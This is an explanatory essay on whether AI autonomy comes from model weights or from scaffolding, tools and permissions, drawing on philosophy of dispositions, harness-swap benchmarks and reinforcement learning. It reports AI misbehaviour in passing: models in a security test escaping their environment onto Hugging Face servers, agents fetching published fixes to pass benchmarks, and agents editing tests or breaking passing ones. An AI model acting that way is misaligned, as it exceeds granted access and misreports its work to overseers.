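# Is AI autonomy an inherent property or a design choice that can be regulated?

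## How a stored model becomes a system that acts

Autonomy in artificial intelligence is the extent to which a system operates without human direction or approval. A chatbot that answers a question and then waits for the next one has very little autonomy, while a coding program that edits files and runs tests for an hour while its user is away has much more. People who build and regulate these systems disagree about where autonomy comes from and how the law can regulate it.

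One side holds that a trained AI model is a stored file that acts only because people connect it to other software, give it tools and grant it permissions, so the law can regulate it much like other tools. The other side holds that turning a capable model into an agent takes little extra effort, and that users, firms and states are under so much pressure to do it that calling it a "choice" is misleading. Both sides are describing the same, relatively simple machinery.

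### The file and the calculation

Training a model produces a very large collection of numbers called weights. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on the developers of the most heavily trained models, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

Developers often store weights in a format named Safetensors, whose layout is given in Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*. The first eight bytes hold the length of a header, which lists each block of numbers with its name, number format, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file contains the numbers. The format has "no executable content", according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, so loading such a file cannot start a program on the machine. An older format, pickle, can run arbitrary code when someone opens a file, which is the main reason Hugging Face wrote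 a replacement. But a malicious program in a pickle file is ordinary software that a person put there, and has nothing to do with what the model learned.

A separate program loads the weights into memory and uses them in a fixed calculation, mostly multiplication and addition. The weights and this calculation together are the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model is run, a process engineers call inference. Software first translates the input text into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then produces new tokens, which software translates back into text. For each new token, the calculation gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the input, and runs the calculation again. Even a paragraph of plain prose therefore needs a program outside the weights to run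 the calculation repeatedly.

When the output ends, the model stops computing, and its weights keep no trace of the conversation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, resends the entire history with each request, which makes every request what Bolin calls stateless. The model seems to remember the user's last message because the software includes that message in the next request.

### From text to action

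A model's text can lead to a file being deleted or an email being sent through a tool call. The prompt, which is everything the model receives as input, includes a list of available operations, each with a name, a short description and the details it needs. Codex's shell tool, for instance, takes a command and a folder to run it in. When the model's output has the form of a request to use a tool, the surrounding software, known as the scaffolding, recognises the request, runs the operation and feeds the result back as new input. Engineers also call this software a harness. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". Without tools, Anthropic's model Claude "can only respond with text", according to the company's *How Claude Code works*.

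By one definition, an agent is a model with scaffolding and tools, working in a loop towards a goal. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. OpenAI's emphasizes doing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes the model directing its own process and use of tools. In *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a body of four British regulators, counts a system that looks things up as an agent only if it uses what it finds in a loop of planning and acting. The same model weights can be used in an agent or in a tool AI, which only returns information or advice and leaves every action to people.

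Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four layers, with the example of an agent that files a traveller's expenses.

- The model supplies the reasoning: it reads the receipts and works out the steps.
- The harness holds the instructions and guardrails, such as a rule to flag anything over a hundred dollars. In engineers' usage it also includes the program that runs the loop.
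- The tools are the services within reach, such as email or the expense software. Without them the agent could read a receipt but not file it.
- The environment is where the agent runs and which files and systems it can get at. A laptop inside a company network exposes far more than a personal phone.

Anthropic regards each layer as both a source of capability and a place where people can exercise oversight. The DRCF instead distinguishes a technical core of models and scaffolding, the outside world, and the interfaces through which people set goals and watch what happens. These interfaces are easy to overlook in a list of layers.

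### One request, followed through the loop

Anthropic's documentation for programmers describes a small job from start to finish. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts contains program code, and tests are short programs that check whether other code behaves as it should.

Before those six words reach a model, other people have written most of the prompt. Bolin lists the parts of a Codex prompt. OpenAI's server adds a system message. The scaffolding's developers supply instructions fitted to the particular model, the standard tools, and rules on what the agent may access and when it must ask for permission. The person who set up the agent can add instructions and more tools. A note on the current folder follows, and the user's sentence comes last. The sandbox, a restricted area in which commands run, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user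 connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

The developer is the company that trained the model, and the deployer is the person or organisation that puts the system to use and sets its permissions. A programmer at a laptop is both the deployer and the user.

| Step | What happens | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The scaffolding sends the user's sentence with the instructions and the list of tools | User: the goal. Scaffolding author: instructions and standard tools. Deployer: permissions and extra rules |
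| First tool call | The model outputs a request to run the tests | Model: the choice of action. Developer: the training behind that choice |
| Execution | The scaffolding runs the command and collects the result, three failures | Scaffolding author: the code that runs it. Deployer: the permission |
| Result fed back | The scaffolding calls the model again with everything so far; the model outputs requests to read the program and its test file | Scaffolding author: the repetition. Model: which files to read |
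| Repair | The model outputs an edit and a request to run the tests again; the scaffolding carries out both, and all three pass | Model: the content of the edit. Deployer or user: permission to change files |
| Stop | The model outputs a sentence of text and no tool call; the scaffolding ends the loop | Model: the output without a call. Scaffolding author: the rule that this means stop |

The user supplied a goal but no steps. The order in which the system ran the tests, opened two files and edited one of them came from the model, not from a script. But ordinary code made every change on the disk by carrying out commands that somebody had permitted. If the user had copied each command into the terminal by hand, the model could have produced the same text, but the system would have been a tool AI. Both sides of the dispute can therefore find support in this trace.

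Different parties also start and stop the loop. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that in loops of this sort, a user's prompt starts the work and the model ends it when it judges the task complete. A programmer can impose an earlier end. A cap of two turns (a turn is one pass through the loop) would have stopped the run above before the edit, and a cap on spending works in a similar way. Without either cap, Anthropic notes, the loop continues until the model is finished, which is fine for a narrow job but can take a long time for a request like "improve this codebase".

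Permissions give a deployer finer control than caps. A deployer can approve some tools in advance, block others, and require a human decision for the rest. A blocked call doesn't end the run. The scaffolding passes the refusal back to the model as its next input, and the model typically produces a different approach or a statement that the work cannot proceed. A deployer who wants to rule out an outcome therefore has to consider the other ways it could come about.

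The approver also doesn't have to be a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) described a default in its coding product, Claude Code, under which users approved each action by hand. Newer versions start interactive sessions in a mode where, Anthropic says, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into risky and acceptable) reviews most actions and blocks the dangerous ones without asking the user. All four layers remain, but the human's role has changed from approving each step to being able to interrupt.

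A model's developer may also write some of the scaffolding and train the model to use particular tools. For web search and some code execution, Anthropic runs the tools and the loop on its own servers, so the customer only switches the tool on, and the customer's program may see only the finished result. Anthropic has also trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with the exact formats of certain tools, including those for shell commands and file editing, so Claude calls these more reliably than a custom tool that does the same thing. Some of the skill of acting is therefore in the weights before anyone deploys the model. Developers add more through reinforcement learning on long tasks, in which they score a model's attempts and adjust it towards what scored well.

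### Capability, agency and autonomy

Much of the dispute comes from treating capability, agency and autonomy as the same thing. Capability is what a system can accomplish when people let it try, usually measured by scores on test tasks. Agency is the capacity to form something like an intention and act on it. Autonomy is how far the system operates without human direction or approval.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shows that one agent can have more agency than another but less autonomy. An agent that can only call a calculator has low agency, but its autonomy is high if it runs all day in the background of an application, working through calculations that nobody checks. An agent with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback on its next actions has higher agency, because it can do far more in the world, but lower autonomy. The definition of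 agency deliberately says "something like" because, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, some people deny that machines have true intentions. They use "intention" broadly to mean whatever prompts an action.

Whether autonomy counts as inherent or chosen depends partly on how it is defined. Feng and colleagues define it by how far developers design an agent to operate without its user, while Lassiter and Bent define it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. A very capable agent that must ask permission before every step has low autonomy by the first definition but may have high, mostly unused autonomy by the second. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about this agent and still disagree about whether its autonomy is inherent or chosen. Using "capability" for what a system could do and "autonomy" for how it actually runs removes the part of the disagreement that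 is only about definitions.

Legislators have not settled on one usage either. The European Union's AI Act covers systems designed to operate "with varying levels of autonomy", and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, require very little autonomy. A system that needs a person to type in every input still counts as having some independence, provided that no human exactly specified its output. An ordinary chatbot meets this standard without taking any action in the world. The Act also separates the model from the system. According to a recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, models are not AI systems on their own and need further components, such as a user interface. California, by contrast, put nearly the same phrase about varying autonomy in its definition of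 the model itself.

### Three questions

"AI autonomy is a design choice" can mean at least three things, and a person can accept any one of them without the others. Similarly, engineers set a car's top speed, and the driver chooses how fast to go. Whether drivers keep to the speed limit depends on police, cameras and fines, so nobody can find out if the limit works by studying the engine.

Whether AI autonomy is inherent depends on how much of the ability to act is in the model's weights and how much is in the scaffolding and tools around it. If most of it is in the scaffolding and tools, a model without them is far from being an agent, and whoever builds them makes the decisive contribution. If most of it is in the weights, anyone with a copy already has the hard part.

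Autonomy should count as a design choice if people can set it separately from capability. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can do this even without changing the model, its tools or its environment. The two already differ in practice, since Anthropic found in its usage data that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. It remains unclear how much useful work people lose by setting autonomy low, and whether those who choose a low setting will keep it.

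For the law to regulate an AI system's autonomy, it isn't enough that the level of autonomy can be adjusted. Someone must also be answerable for the level chosen. The candidates in the trace above are the developer, the scaffolding author, the deployer and the user. One company may fill two of these roles, as Anthropic does when it runs the tools itself and so is both developer and scaffolding author. With open weights, which anyone can download, run and change, the person who writes the scaffolding and grants the permissions may be someone the developer has never heard of.

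## The argument that a model is only an inert file

The usual case for calling AI autonomy a choice starts from the stored file and has four premises:

1. Stored weights do nothing.
2. Acting requires code, hardware, tools and permissions, and people supply them.
3. A property that appears only once people add parts belongs to the additions.
4. What people add they can leave out, and the law can forbid them to add it.

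If all four hold, a system's autonomy is a choice that people make, and the law can govern it like other choices.

Premise 1 is true. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) lists the first ten weights of Llama 3 70b, then one of the strongest models that anyone could download. The list begins 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, and Howard observed that such numbers "can't, on their own, do anything". The code that runs Llama 3 adds little by itself. It is under 300 lines long and outputs another list of numbers.

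Howard, an AI researcher, was criticising SB 1047, a California bill on large models that the governor later vetoed. Howard distinguished releasing a model, which means giving other people its weights and code, from deploying it, which means building and running a system that uses them. Howard reasoned that harm can only follow deployment, and so wanted legislators to regulate deployed systems and leave release alone. The bill also required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down, which Howard thought pointless for a list of numbers. Howard made an exception for developers who connect a model to outside systems during training, because they have already deployed it. That exception matters more now that developers use reinforcement learning on long tasks, in which the model works with tools in a loop well before release. If those tools reach outside systems, the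 training run is a deployment by Howard's definition.

*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) gives a current version of the policy, arguing that governance should focus on the layer "where model outputs become action". It adds that the firms that sell access to models are often in the best position to stop abuse, because they can see new accounts, payments and patterns of use. But Stout also describes an incident that complicates premise 2. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal security test, its models had combined several previously unknown software flaws, escaped the test environment and run commands on Hugging Face's servers. People had supplied the code, hardware and tools, but nobody had given the models permission to enter another company's machines. Premise 2 is right about what an agent needs to get started, but an agent can sometimes obtain access that people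 meant to withhold.

### Two arguments about agency

Another argument for the same conclusion starts from what it means to be an agent. At Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that AI is an agent and "not just another tool". People decide what to do with a knife, but he described AI as a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). Fortune (2023) reported an earlier talk in which he called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself". Harari's claim about decisions stayed the same while the label changed from tool to agent, so his argument can't depend much on the label.

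Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replied to an earlier statement of Harari's view. Margaryan, a professor of digitalisation at Copenhagen Business School, argues that AI is a tool, not a competitor or collaborator. In Margaryan's account, an agent acts with forethought and intention, adjusts its own conduct and reflects on it, and machines are "currently not capable of" any of that. This claim is stronger than the inert-file argument, because it applies to a coding agent halfway through a job as well as to a file on a disk. It is also easier to overturn, since new machines could make it false. Margaryan also argues that AI should stay under human control and serve human purposes. Someone can agree with that and still think that the systems now in use aren't tools in the ordinary sense. People who fear that AI is slipping out of human control have more reason than most to say that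 it should remain a tool.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, go further and deny that agency is a property of any individual, human or machine. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that an entity becomes an agent when others treat it as one and hold it to account. They divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise or blame and having rights and duties. All six definitions of agents they examined from 1990s AI research included control over behaviour, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any part of accountability.

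Current AI systems fall short of this standard. Timaite and Castelle ask whether a user would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return. They also warn of "agency washing", in which a company avoids blame by attributing its product's failures to the product's own decisions. Their theory supports the sceptic against Harari, but it doesn't support premise 3. If agency depends on how people treat a system, it is no more a property of the scaffolding than of the weights.

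A definition that requires accountability can exclude systems that operate without human direction. An AI system can wipe a company's database without human direction, whether or not anyone regards it as answerable. Even if Timaite and Castelle are right about the word "agency", regulators would still need to know what makes systems run unsupervised.

### Salt, a chess engine and a sleeping person

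Premise 3 has to show that autonomy belongs to the additions and not to the model. Applied to ordinary things, it gives odd results.

Salt in a jar doesn't dissolve until someone adds water, but sand doesn't dissolve even then, so the salt must contribute something that it already had in the jar. Premise 3 implies instead that solubility belongs to the water. Philosophers call solubility a disposition, a property that a thing has now because of what it would do under certain conditions. A glass can be fragile and never break, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) notes that a thing can have a disposition without ever displaying it.

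By the same test, weights have dispositions. Howard explains that training starts with random numbers and adjusts them little by little. Running the 300 lines of Llama code on the random numbers would produce gibberish, while running it on the trained numbers produces sensible answers. Since the code is identical, the difference must lie in the weights. A file can be inert and still have a disposition to produce particular behaviour when a computer runs it.

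A program on a disk is a closer comparison. It too needs an operating system and a processor, but the tax rules in an accounting program are in the program, not the processor. The sceptic may answer that a program contains instructions, while weights are only data. Santora argues this in *Is an AI Model Software?*, on the grounds that a weights file has no loops or branches and no processor can execute it directly. But Santora later added a note accepting that weights can do the work of the "if" and "else" branches in ordinary software. A reader pointed out that queries in the database language SQL also have no loops or branches and need an engine to run them.

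If weights are only data, people have less control over them than over software. *AI Is Not Software* (2024) agrees that a model isn't software, because people write a program's instructions and can test each part against its intended purpose, whereas nobody chose the individual numbers in a model. There is therefore no faulty line of code to correct when a model misbehaves.

The chess engine is a better example for the sceptic. It can't play while it is only stored on a disk, and someone has to start it and enter the opponent's moves. Its playing strength is still a property of the engine, because swapping in a weaker one and changing nothing else makes the results worse. But even the strongest engine can't enter a tournament on its own, and its operator can switch it off in the middle of a game. Its autonomy therefore depends on what the operator lets it do.

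An engine's strength can also have more than one source. Many engines combine a trained network with a hand-written search procedure, and play worse if either is removed. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, describes dispositions that come in pairs, where two things jointly produce a response, as salt and water do when salt dissolves. A model and its scaffolding are also such a pair. Asking which of the two is responsible for the response is often a mistake, although experiments that swap one part and keep the other can measure how much each contributes.

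A sleeping person seems furthest from a file. Yet someone who speaks French still speaks French at four in the morning, and still believes that Paris is in France. To have a belief, according to Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, is to be disposed to behave suitably in certain circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, because she can't do it where she is. A capable model without tools resembles her. (The comparison needs care. The encyclopedia reserves the word "ability" for agents, so applying it to a model would assume the point in dispute. "Disposition" assumes nothing of the kind.)

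A sleeping person can wake up unaided, but model weights do nothing until someone runs them. A closer comparison is a translator under anaesthetic whom only a doctor can wake. She still knows French, but the doctor controls when she can use it. Similarly, a model keeps its capabilities when it isn't running, but whoever runs it controls when they are used.

### Who holds the trigger

These cases defeat premise 3, but the sceptic has replies.

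Acting when connected doesn't prove that a model's weights had a disposition to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Lewis's example of a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. Someone nearby who hates styrofoam will tear the dish apart if they hear that sound. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile, because the person does the breaking. Scaffolding can likewise produce a system's actions. If a programmer has scripted every step of a job and the model only fills in a customer's name, the system acts but the model contributes almost nothing to the action. The disposition objection shows that weights can carry a tendency to act, but whether a given model's weights do is a question of evidence.

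The more important reply is that dispositions need triggers, and people control the triggers. On this view the sceptic can give up premise 3, since controlling one necessary condition is enough to prevent the behaviour. A cook can smother a pan fire by cutting off its air with a lid, without believing that flammability is a property of air. Similarly, someone who withholds tools and permissions from a model prevents it from acting through them, wherever the disposition lies.

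The sceptic can add that some dispositions depend on surroundings. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker noticed that his key can lose its disposition to open his front door without changing, if he replaces the lock. Others answer that the key's real disposition is to open locks of a certain type, and that it keeps that disposition. Jennifer McKitrick defends the original point with further cases, such as vulnerability. A town becomes less vulnerable when its people build a wall around it, even if nothing inside changes. A model has dispositions of both kinds. It keeps its disposition to output suitable commands when a loop offers it a shell wherever the file is copied, but it loses its disposition to delete the files on a particular laptop when the owner revokes access.

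The trigger reply preserves much of the sceptic's practical conclusion, but it has two weaknesses. First, in an agent's loop, a person supplies the first trigger and the system supplies most of the others, because each tool result becomes the input for the next call. The user who typed one sentence about failing tests didn't trigger the edit to the file in the way that a cook adds salt to water. Second, the user can still stop the loop, but doing so takes attention and, if the agent is fast, good timing.

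The other weakness concerns what happens when a barrier fails. Philosophers disagree about whether a fragile glass in thick packing is still disposed to break when struck. Some say that it is, and that the packing masks the disposition. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, likewise counts a vase in bubblewrap as fragile. Others, including Sungho Choi, say that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without the packing. The disagreement hardly matters to a regulator, because both sides expect the glass to break if it is struck after someone removes the packing. Similarly, the safety of a model behind a permission system depends on both the model and the permission system.

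The law can regulate a dangerous disposition before anything triggers it, which weakens the case for ignoring models until someone deploys them. Fire-safety rules for furniture, for example, limit how easily a sofa can catch fire, even though it won't burn until something like a dropped cigarette ignites it. A law could similarly regulate a model's deployment, its dispositions or both, and the model's inertness doesn't settle which is best.

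### Three senses of "inherent"

Much of the argument between Harari and the sceptics comes from using "inherent" for three different claims.

Premises 1 and 2 refute the claim that autonomy is present in the weights alone, so that the file acts without anything else. Harari's remark about the knife sounds like a version of that claim, but it can be read more charitably as saying that once people put AI to use, they no longer choose everything it does. The coding example supports this weaker claim, since the user set a goal and the model picked the steps. On that reading, the inert-file argument doesn't answer Harari, because his point doesn't depend on what a file does at rest.

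The weights could instead have a disposition towards autonomous action, which shows when someone runs them with tools and lets the loop continue. The inert-file argument doesn't rule this out, because only premise 3 counted against it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give a reason to expect such dispositions. They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, which include representing the surroundings, pursuing goals, planning, learning from results and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner has some of these to a low degree. In their view, acting and seeing what happens is one of the main ways a system becomes intelligent, so agency isn't something people add to an intelligent system. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, got better as its developers removed human input.

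Chai and Railton's argument is strongest for training on long tasks. It is weaker for a finished model, which learns during a job only from what the scaffolding feeds back. They also accept that people still set most of the end goals for current systems, which are mainly free to choose sub-goals and plans. A model could be disposed to find means to an end and still have no goals until somebody gives it one.

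Finally, "inherent" may mean inevitable in practice, that is, people will turn capable models into agents even though they could choose not to. The inert-file argument has no bearing on this claim, just as knowing that a cigarette does nothing in its packet doesn't help predict how many people will smoke. Whether people build agents depends on what they want, what their rivals do and what burdens the law imposes.

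The last two claims, that autonomy is inherent as a disposition and that it is inevitable, are independent. If a model's weights had a strong disposition to act, but every company with a copy offered it only for answering questions, autonomy would be inherent as a disposition but not inevitable. Autonomy could also be inevitable in practice when nearly all of it came from scaffolding instead of the weights, if every firm added that scaffolding.

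### Whether real intentions matter

Margaryan could accept everything said so far about dispositions and still deny that AI systems are agents, because a disposition isn't an intention. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water but doesn't intend to. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way of talking about intentions without asking what goes on inside a system. Tracing a chess computer's circuits or reading its program to predict its moves would take far too long. A human opponent does better by assuming that it wants to win and working out which move would be best. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains that anything whose behaviour people can predict successfully, and most efficiently, in this way counts as an intentional system. Good chess computers qualify, whether or not they "really" want to win.

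The efficiency requirement keeps the idea from applying to everything. One could say that a motion-sensitive light switch "wants" to light the room when someone enters, but knowing how it is wired gives the same prediction more easily. For a coding agent, the intentional stance (treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals) is often the only quick way to predict its next step. Someone who knows that the agent has to make the tests pass can expect it to open the test file, and should perhaps worry that it will change the tests instead of the program.

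Not everyone accepts that successful prediction is enough. John Searle held that intentions have a biological origin, so a machine that manipulates symbols correctly still understands nothing. Timaite and Castelle object that researchers who test language models for deception often tell the model in its prompt to want something, and so treat it as an agent before they have any results. This is a fair criticism of calling the results evidence of a hidden will. It matters less for prediction, because users also give agents goals in their prompts, and it is useful to know what a system does with those goals.

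Most regulation depends on predicting how a system will behave. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi, which is told its destination by the passenger but has to make split-second decisions with no time to consult anyone. A regulator needs to know how often the car fails to stop for a pedestrian, and under what conditions. Timaite and Castelle themselves use the example of California, which has both granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars. The state did so without first establishing whether a car can have intentions.

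Intentions matter more when people assign blame, and there the intentional stance can mislead. A firm may find it useful to predict its product's behavior by asking what the product is trying to do, but that doesn't make the product, rather than the firm, responsible for the damage. Separating prediction from blame addresses much of the worry about agency washing. It also lets Harari and Margaryan support the same safety rule while still disagreeing about the word "agent".

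### Whose choice it is

According to Premise 4, people can leave the parts out because people are the ones who add them. These people include a developer in California, a firm that builds products on the developer's model, and a hobbyist with a downloaded copy. Each of them can decline to build an agent, but it doesn't follow that they can all decline together, just as one spectator in a standing crowd can sit down without getting everyone else to sit. Competition among them makes it even harder for all of them to decline.

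Dividing up responsibility helps to some extent because it specifies which people are responsible. *Responsibility follows control* (2026) proposes that those who control a choice should answer for it: developers for training and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. This division works best when each of them can be found and their choices stay separate.

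Neither hosting a model nor releasing its weights is safe. According to Stout, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A provider can at least look for such accounts on its own service. Stout prefers to place control at the point where outputs become action, but no provider is present at that point when someone runs downloaded weights on private hardware. Control then belongs to the person whom the law may most want to control.

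Later users can also undo earlier choices. Howard describes Qwen 2 72b, a Chinese model trained to follow the Communist Party's positions, which answered that Taiwan had never been a country. Other developers trained it further, for about 0.03% of the original training time, and their version called Taiwan a sovereign state with a disputed status. A restriction on taking actions is not the same as a political opinion, but whoever holds the weights can retrain the model to change either. Howard (2024), in *Politicians can't change math*, concludes that nobody can guarantee that a released model will never cause harm, because others can change it. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Howard's position that the law should leave release alone. If release lets anyone remove the developer's restrictions, the law has to reach every deployer who might do so.

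## How much of an agent lies in its weights

Researchers can measure how much of an agent's ability comes from its weights by swapping the model while keeping the scaffolding fixed and seeing how much the success rate changes. Then they keep the model and change the scaffolding.

The test also needs a control. Software picks each token partly at random, so the same model in the same scaffolding can solve a task once and fail it the next time. A swap is informative only if it changes the results more than rerunning the same system does.

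### Swapping models and swapping harnesses

Liu and Han (2026) included that control in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in three harnesses (the engineers' word for scaffolding) and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. Two of the harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with many tools and long instructions. The third, mini-SWE-agent, is close to the minimum that will work, with the command line as its only tool. Its developers advertise it as an agent in 100 lines of code. Its standing instructions and tool descriptions take up about 800 tokens, compared with 16,600 for Claude Code.

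The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source projects. An agent solves a task if the changed program passes tests that the agent can't see. The table below shows how three of the seven models did on the 45 hardest tasks. Cells with several numbers show repeat runs.

| Tasks solved out of 45 | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
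| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

Differences down a column show what the model contributes. In mini-SWE-agent, replacing the small Qwen model with Claude Opus 5.5 raises the first-run score from 15 tasks to 37, and in the other two harnesses the gain is 25 and 27 tasks. Differences across a row show what the harness contributes. The widest first-run gap is 4 tasks for Qwen, 6 for DeepSeek and 2 for Claude. Scores within a cell differ by up to 2 tasks by chance, so Claude's gap may be chance too. DeepSeek's probably isn't, since OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 6 or 7 tasks in both runs. But on 445 other tasks, most of them easier, the same two harnesses were less than two points apart with the same model.

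Comparing only a weak model with a strong one exaggerates the contrast, so it is better to look at all seven models. Liu and Han counted how many of the 45 tasks changed from solved to failed, or the reverse, between two runs. Swapping the model changed a median of 26% of the tasks. Swapping the harness changed 13%, the same as running an unchanged system again. They also found that removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, removing its command line or going back to a year-old release each left Claude Opus 5 within one task of its usual score.

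Other comparisons support the same conclusion. Vals AI froze its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard in September 2026 because the best scores had nearly reached the maximum. Of its 88 entries, 84 use the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, and their scores range from 7.8% for Command A to 97.0% for Claude Opus 5. In that harness, OpenAI's GPT 5 scored 69.0% and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2%. Vals AI also tried GPT 5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own product, where it scored 76.4%, about six points less than in mini-SWE-agent. The SWE-bench team had set up its own leaderboard with mini-SWE-agent so that people could compare models rather than whole systems.

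*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task accounted for 31.7% of the variance in outcome, the model for 2.65% and the harness for 0.29%. Nearly all the rest was variation from run to run. By this measure the model mattered about nine times as much as the harness, though both effects were small because all three models solved most of the tasks in every harness.

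The size of the gap depends heavily on which models and harnesses people compare. Claude Opus 5 leads the next model on the Vals AI list by 0.6 points, which is less than many harness differences. Every harness in these studies had a working loop and a way to run commands. None of the studies tested a model without them, because the score would obviously be zero. Replacing one good harness with another generally changes the results less than replacing the model, but an agent needs both. The swap test shows that anyone who has the weights of a capable model can turn it into a capable coding agent with a small, generic program that is free to download.

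### When the harness makes a difference

Some studies have found much larger harness effects. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context. Claude Code's standing instructions alone would fill about four-fifths of that space. One version of the harness kept the whole conversation in order, while the other shortened old tool results as the space filled up and intervened when the work stalled or repeated itself. With the same weights, the model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Three other models also did better with the second version.

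Liu and Han mention a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. In their own clearest case, OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points on one Qwen model, probably because, unlike Claude Code, it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. In most of these cases, the better harness removes an obstacle to an ability already in the weights. Lewis's harness did a bit more, since detecting stalled work is part of a supervisor's job.

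Such obstacles matter less as context windows grow and harnesses mature. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models in three harnesses besides mini-SWE-agent, and none of the three harnesses raised any model's score. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 points in success between harnesses, but a 40-fold difference in tokens used per solved task, which would matter a great deal to a company paying for them.

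An agent's weights and scaffolding can also become dependent on each other. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested three models in each of six harnesses and found that a model's strengths in one harness didn't carry over reliably to another. Liu and Han cite a finding that models trained on recordings from one harness scored up to 29 points lower in a different one, while the original models varied far less. Training had fitted the weights to a particular set of tools. These results weaken the idea that every agent can be neatly divided between its weights and its scaffolding.

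### What a success rate leaves out

In a benchmark run, the system gets a goal and works in a loop until it stops or hits a limit, with no person approving its actions. Every system in the table above therefore ran with nearly the same, very high autonomy, and the scores measure capability under that condition. If a deployer had a person review every command and that person approved them all, the system would have very little autonomy but could get about the same score. The scores also don't measure whether a system would stop when told to, or ask a question when its instructions were unclear.

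A passing result can even be misleading about an agent's capability. When Liu and Han first ran their tests with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the published fix from GitHub. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network. Agents that do more than people meant to allow are also a problem in real use, and a passing result can hide it.

Two systems with similar scores can also behave quite differently. *BOBA* counted how often an agent broke tests that had passed before it started. With the same weights, GLM-5.3-Flash did this in 26% of cases under mini-SWE-agent and in 36% to 62% under the other harnesses. Someone who compared only success rates would have concluded that the harness made no useful difference and missed the extra broken tests.

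### How training builds an agent

The weights of recent models contain so much of the agent because developers train them on agents' work. The usual method goes roughly like this:

1. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and then to imitate examples of good answers.
2. They build thousands of tasks, each with a place to work, some tools and an automatic grader. For a coding task the grader may just run tests.
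3. The model attempts the same task several times, in a loop with tools, as it would in use.
4. The grader scores each attempt, often only at the end.
5. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that what the model did in its better attempts becomes more likely, and what it did in its worse attempts less likely.

One common algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. It gives each attempt an "advantage", which is the attempt's distance from the average score of its group, measured in units of the group's spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a simple formula for what happens to a behaviour under this algorithm. In each batch of training, the behaviour's log-weight (how strongly the model favours it, on a logarithmic scale) changes by

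Δθ = κη × π × Ā

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is the average advantage of those attempts, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at fixing a bug and two succeed. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. In four of the attempts, including both successes, the model ran the tests again after its last edit. Those four have an average advantage of 0.58, so the habit of running a final check gains 0.5 × 0.58, or 0.29, times the constant. The other four have an average advantage of −0.58, so skipping the check loses the same amount. After enough batches, the model nearly always runs the final check, though nobody wrote a rule requiring it.

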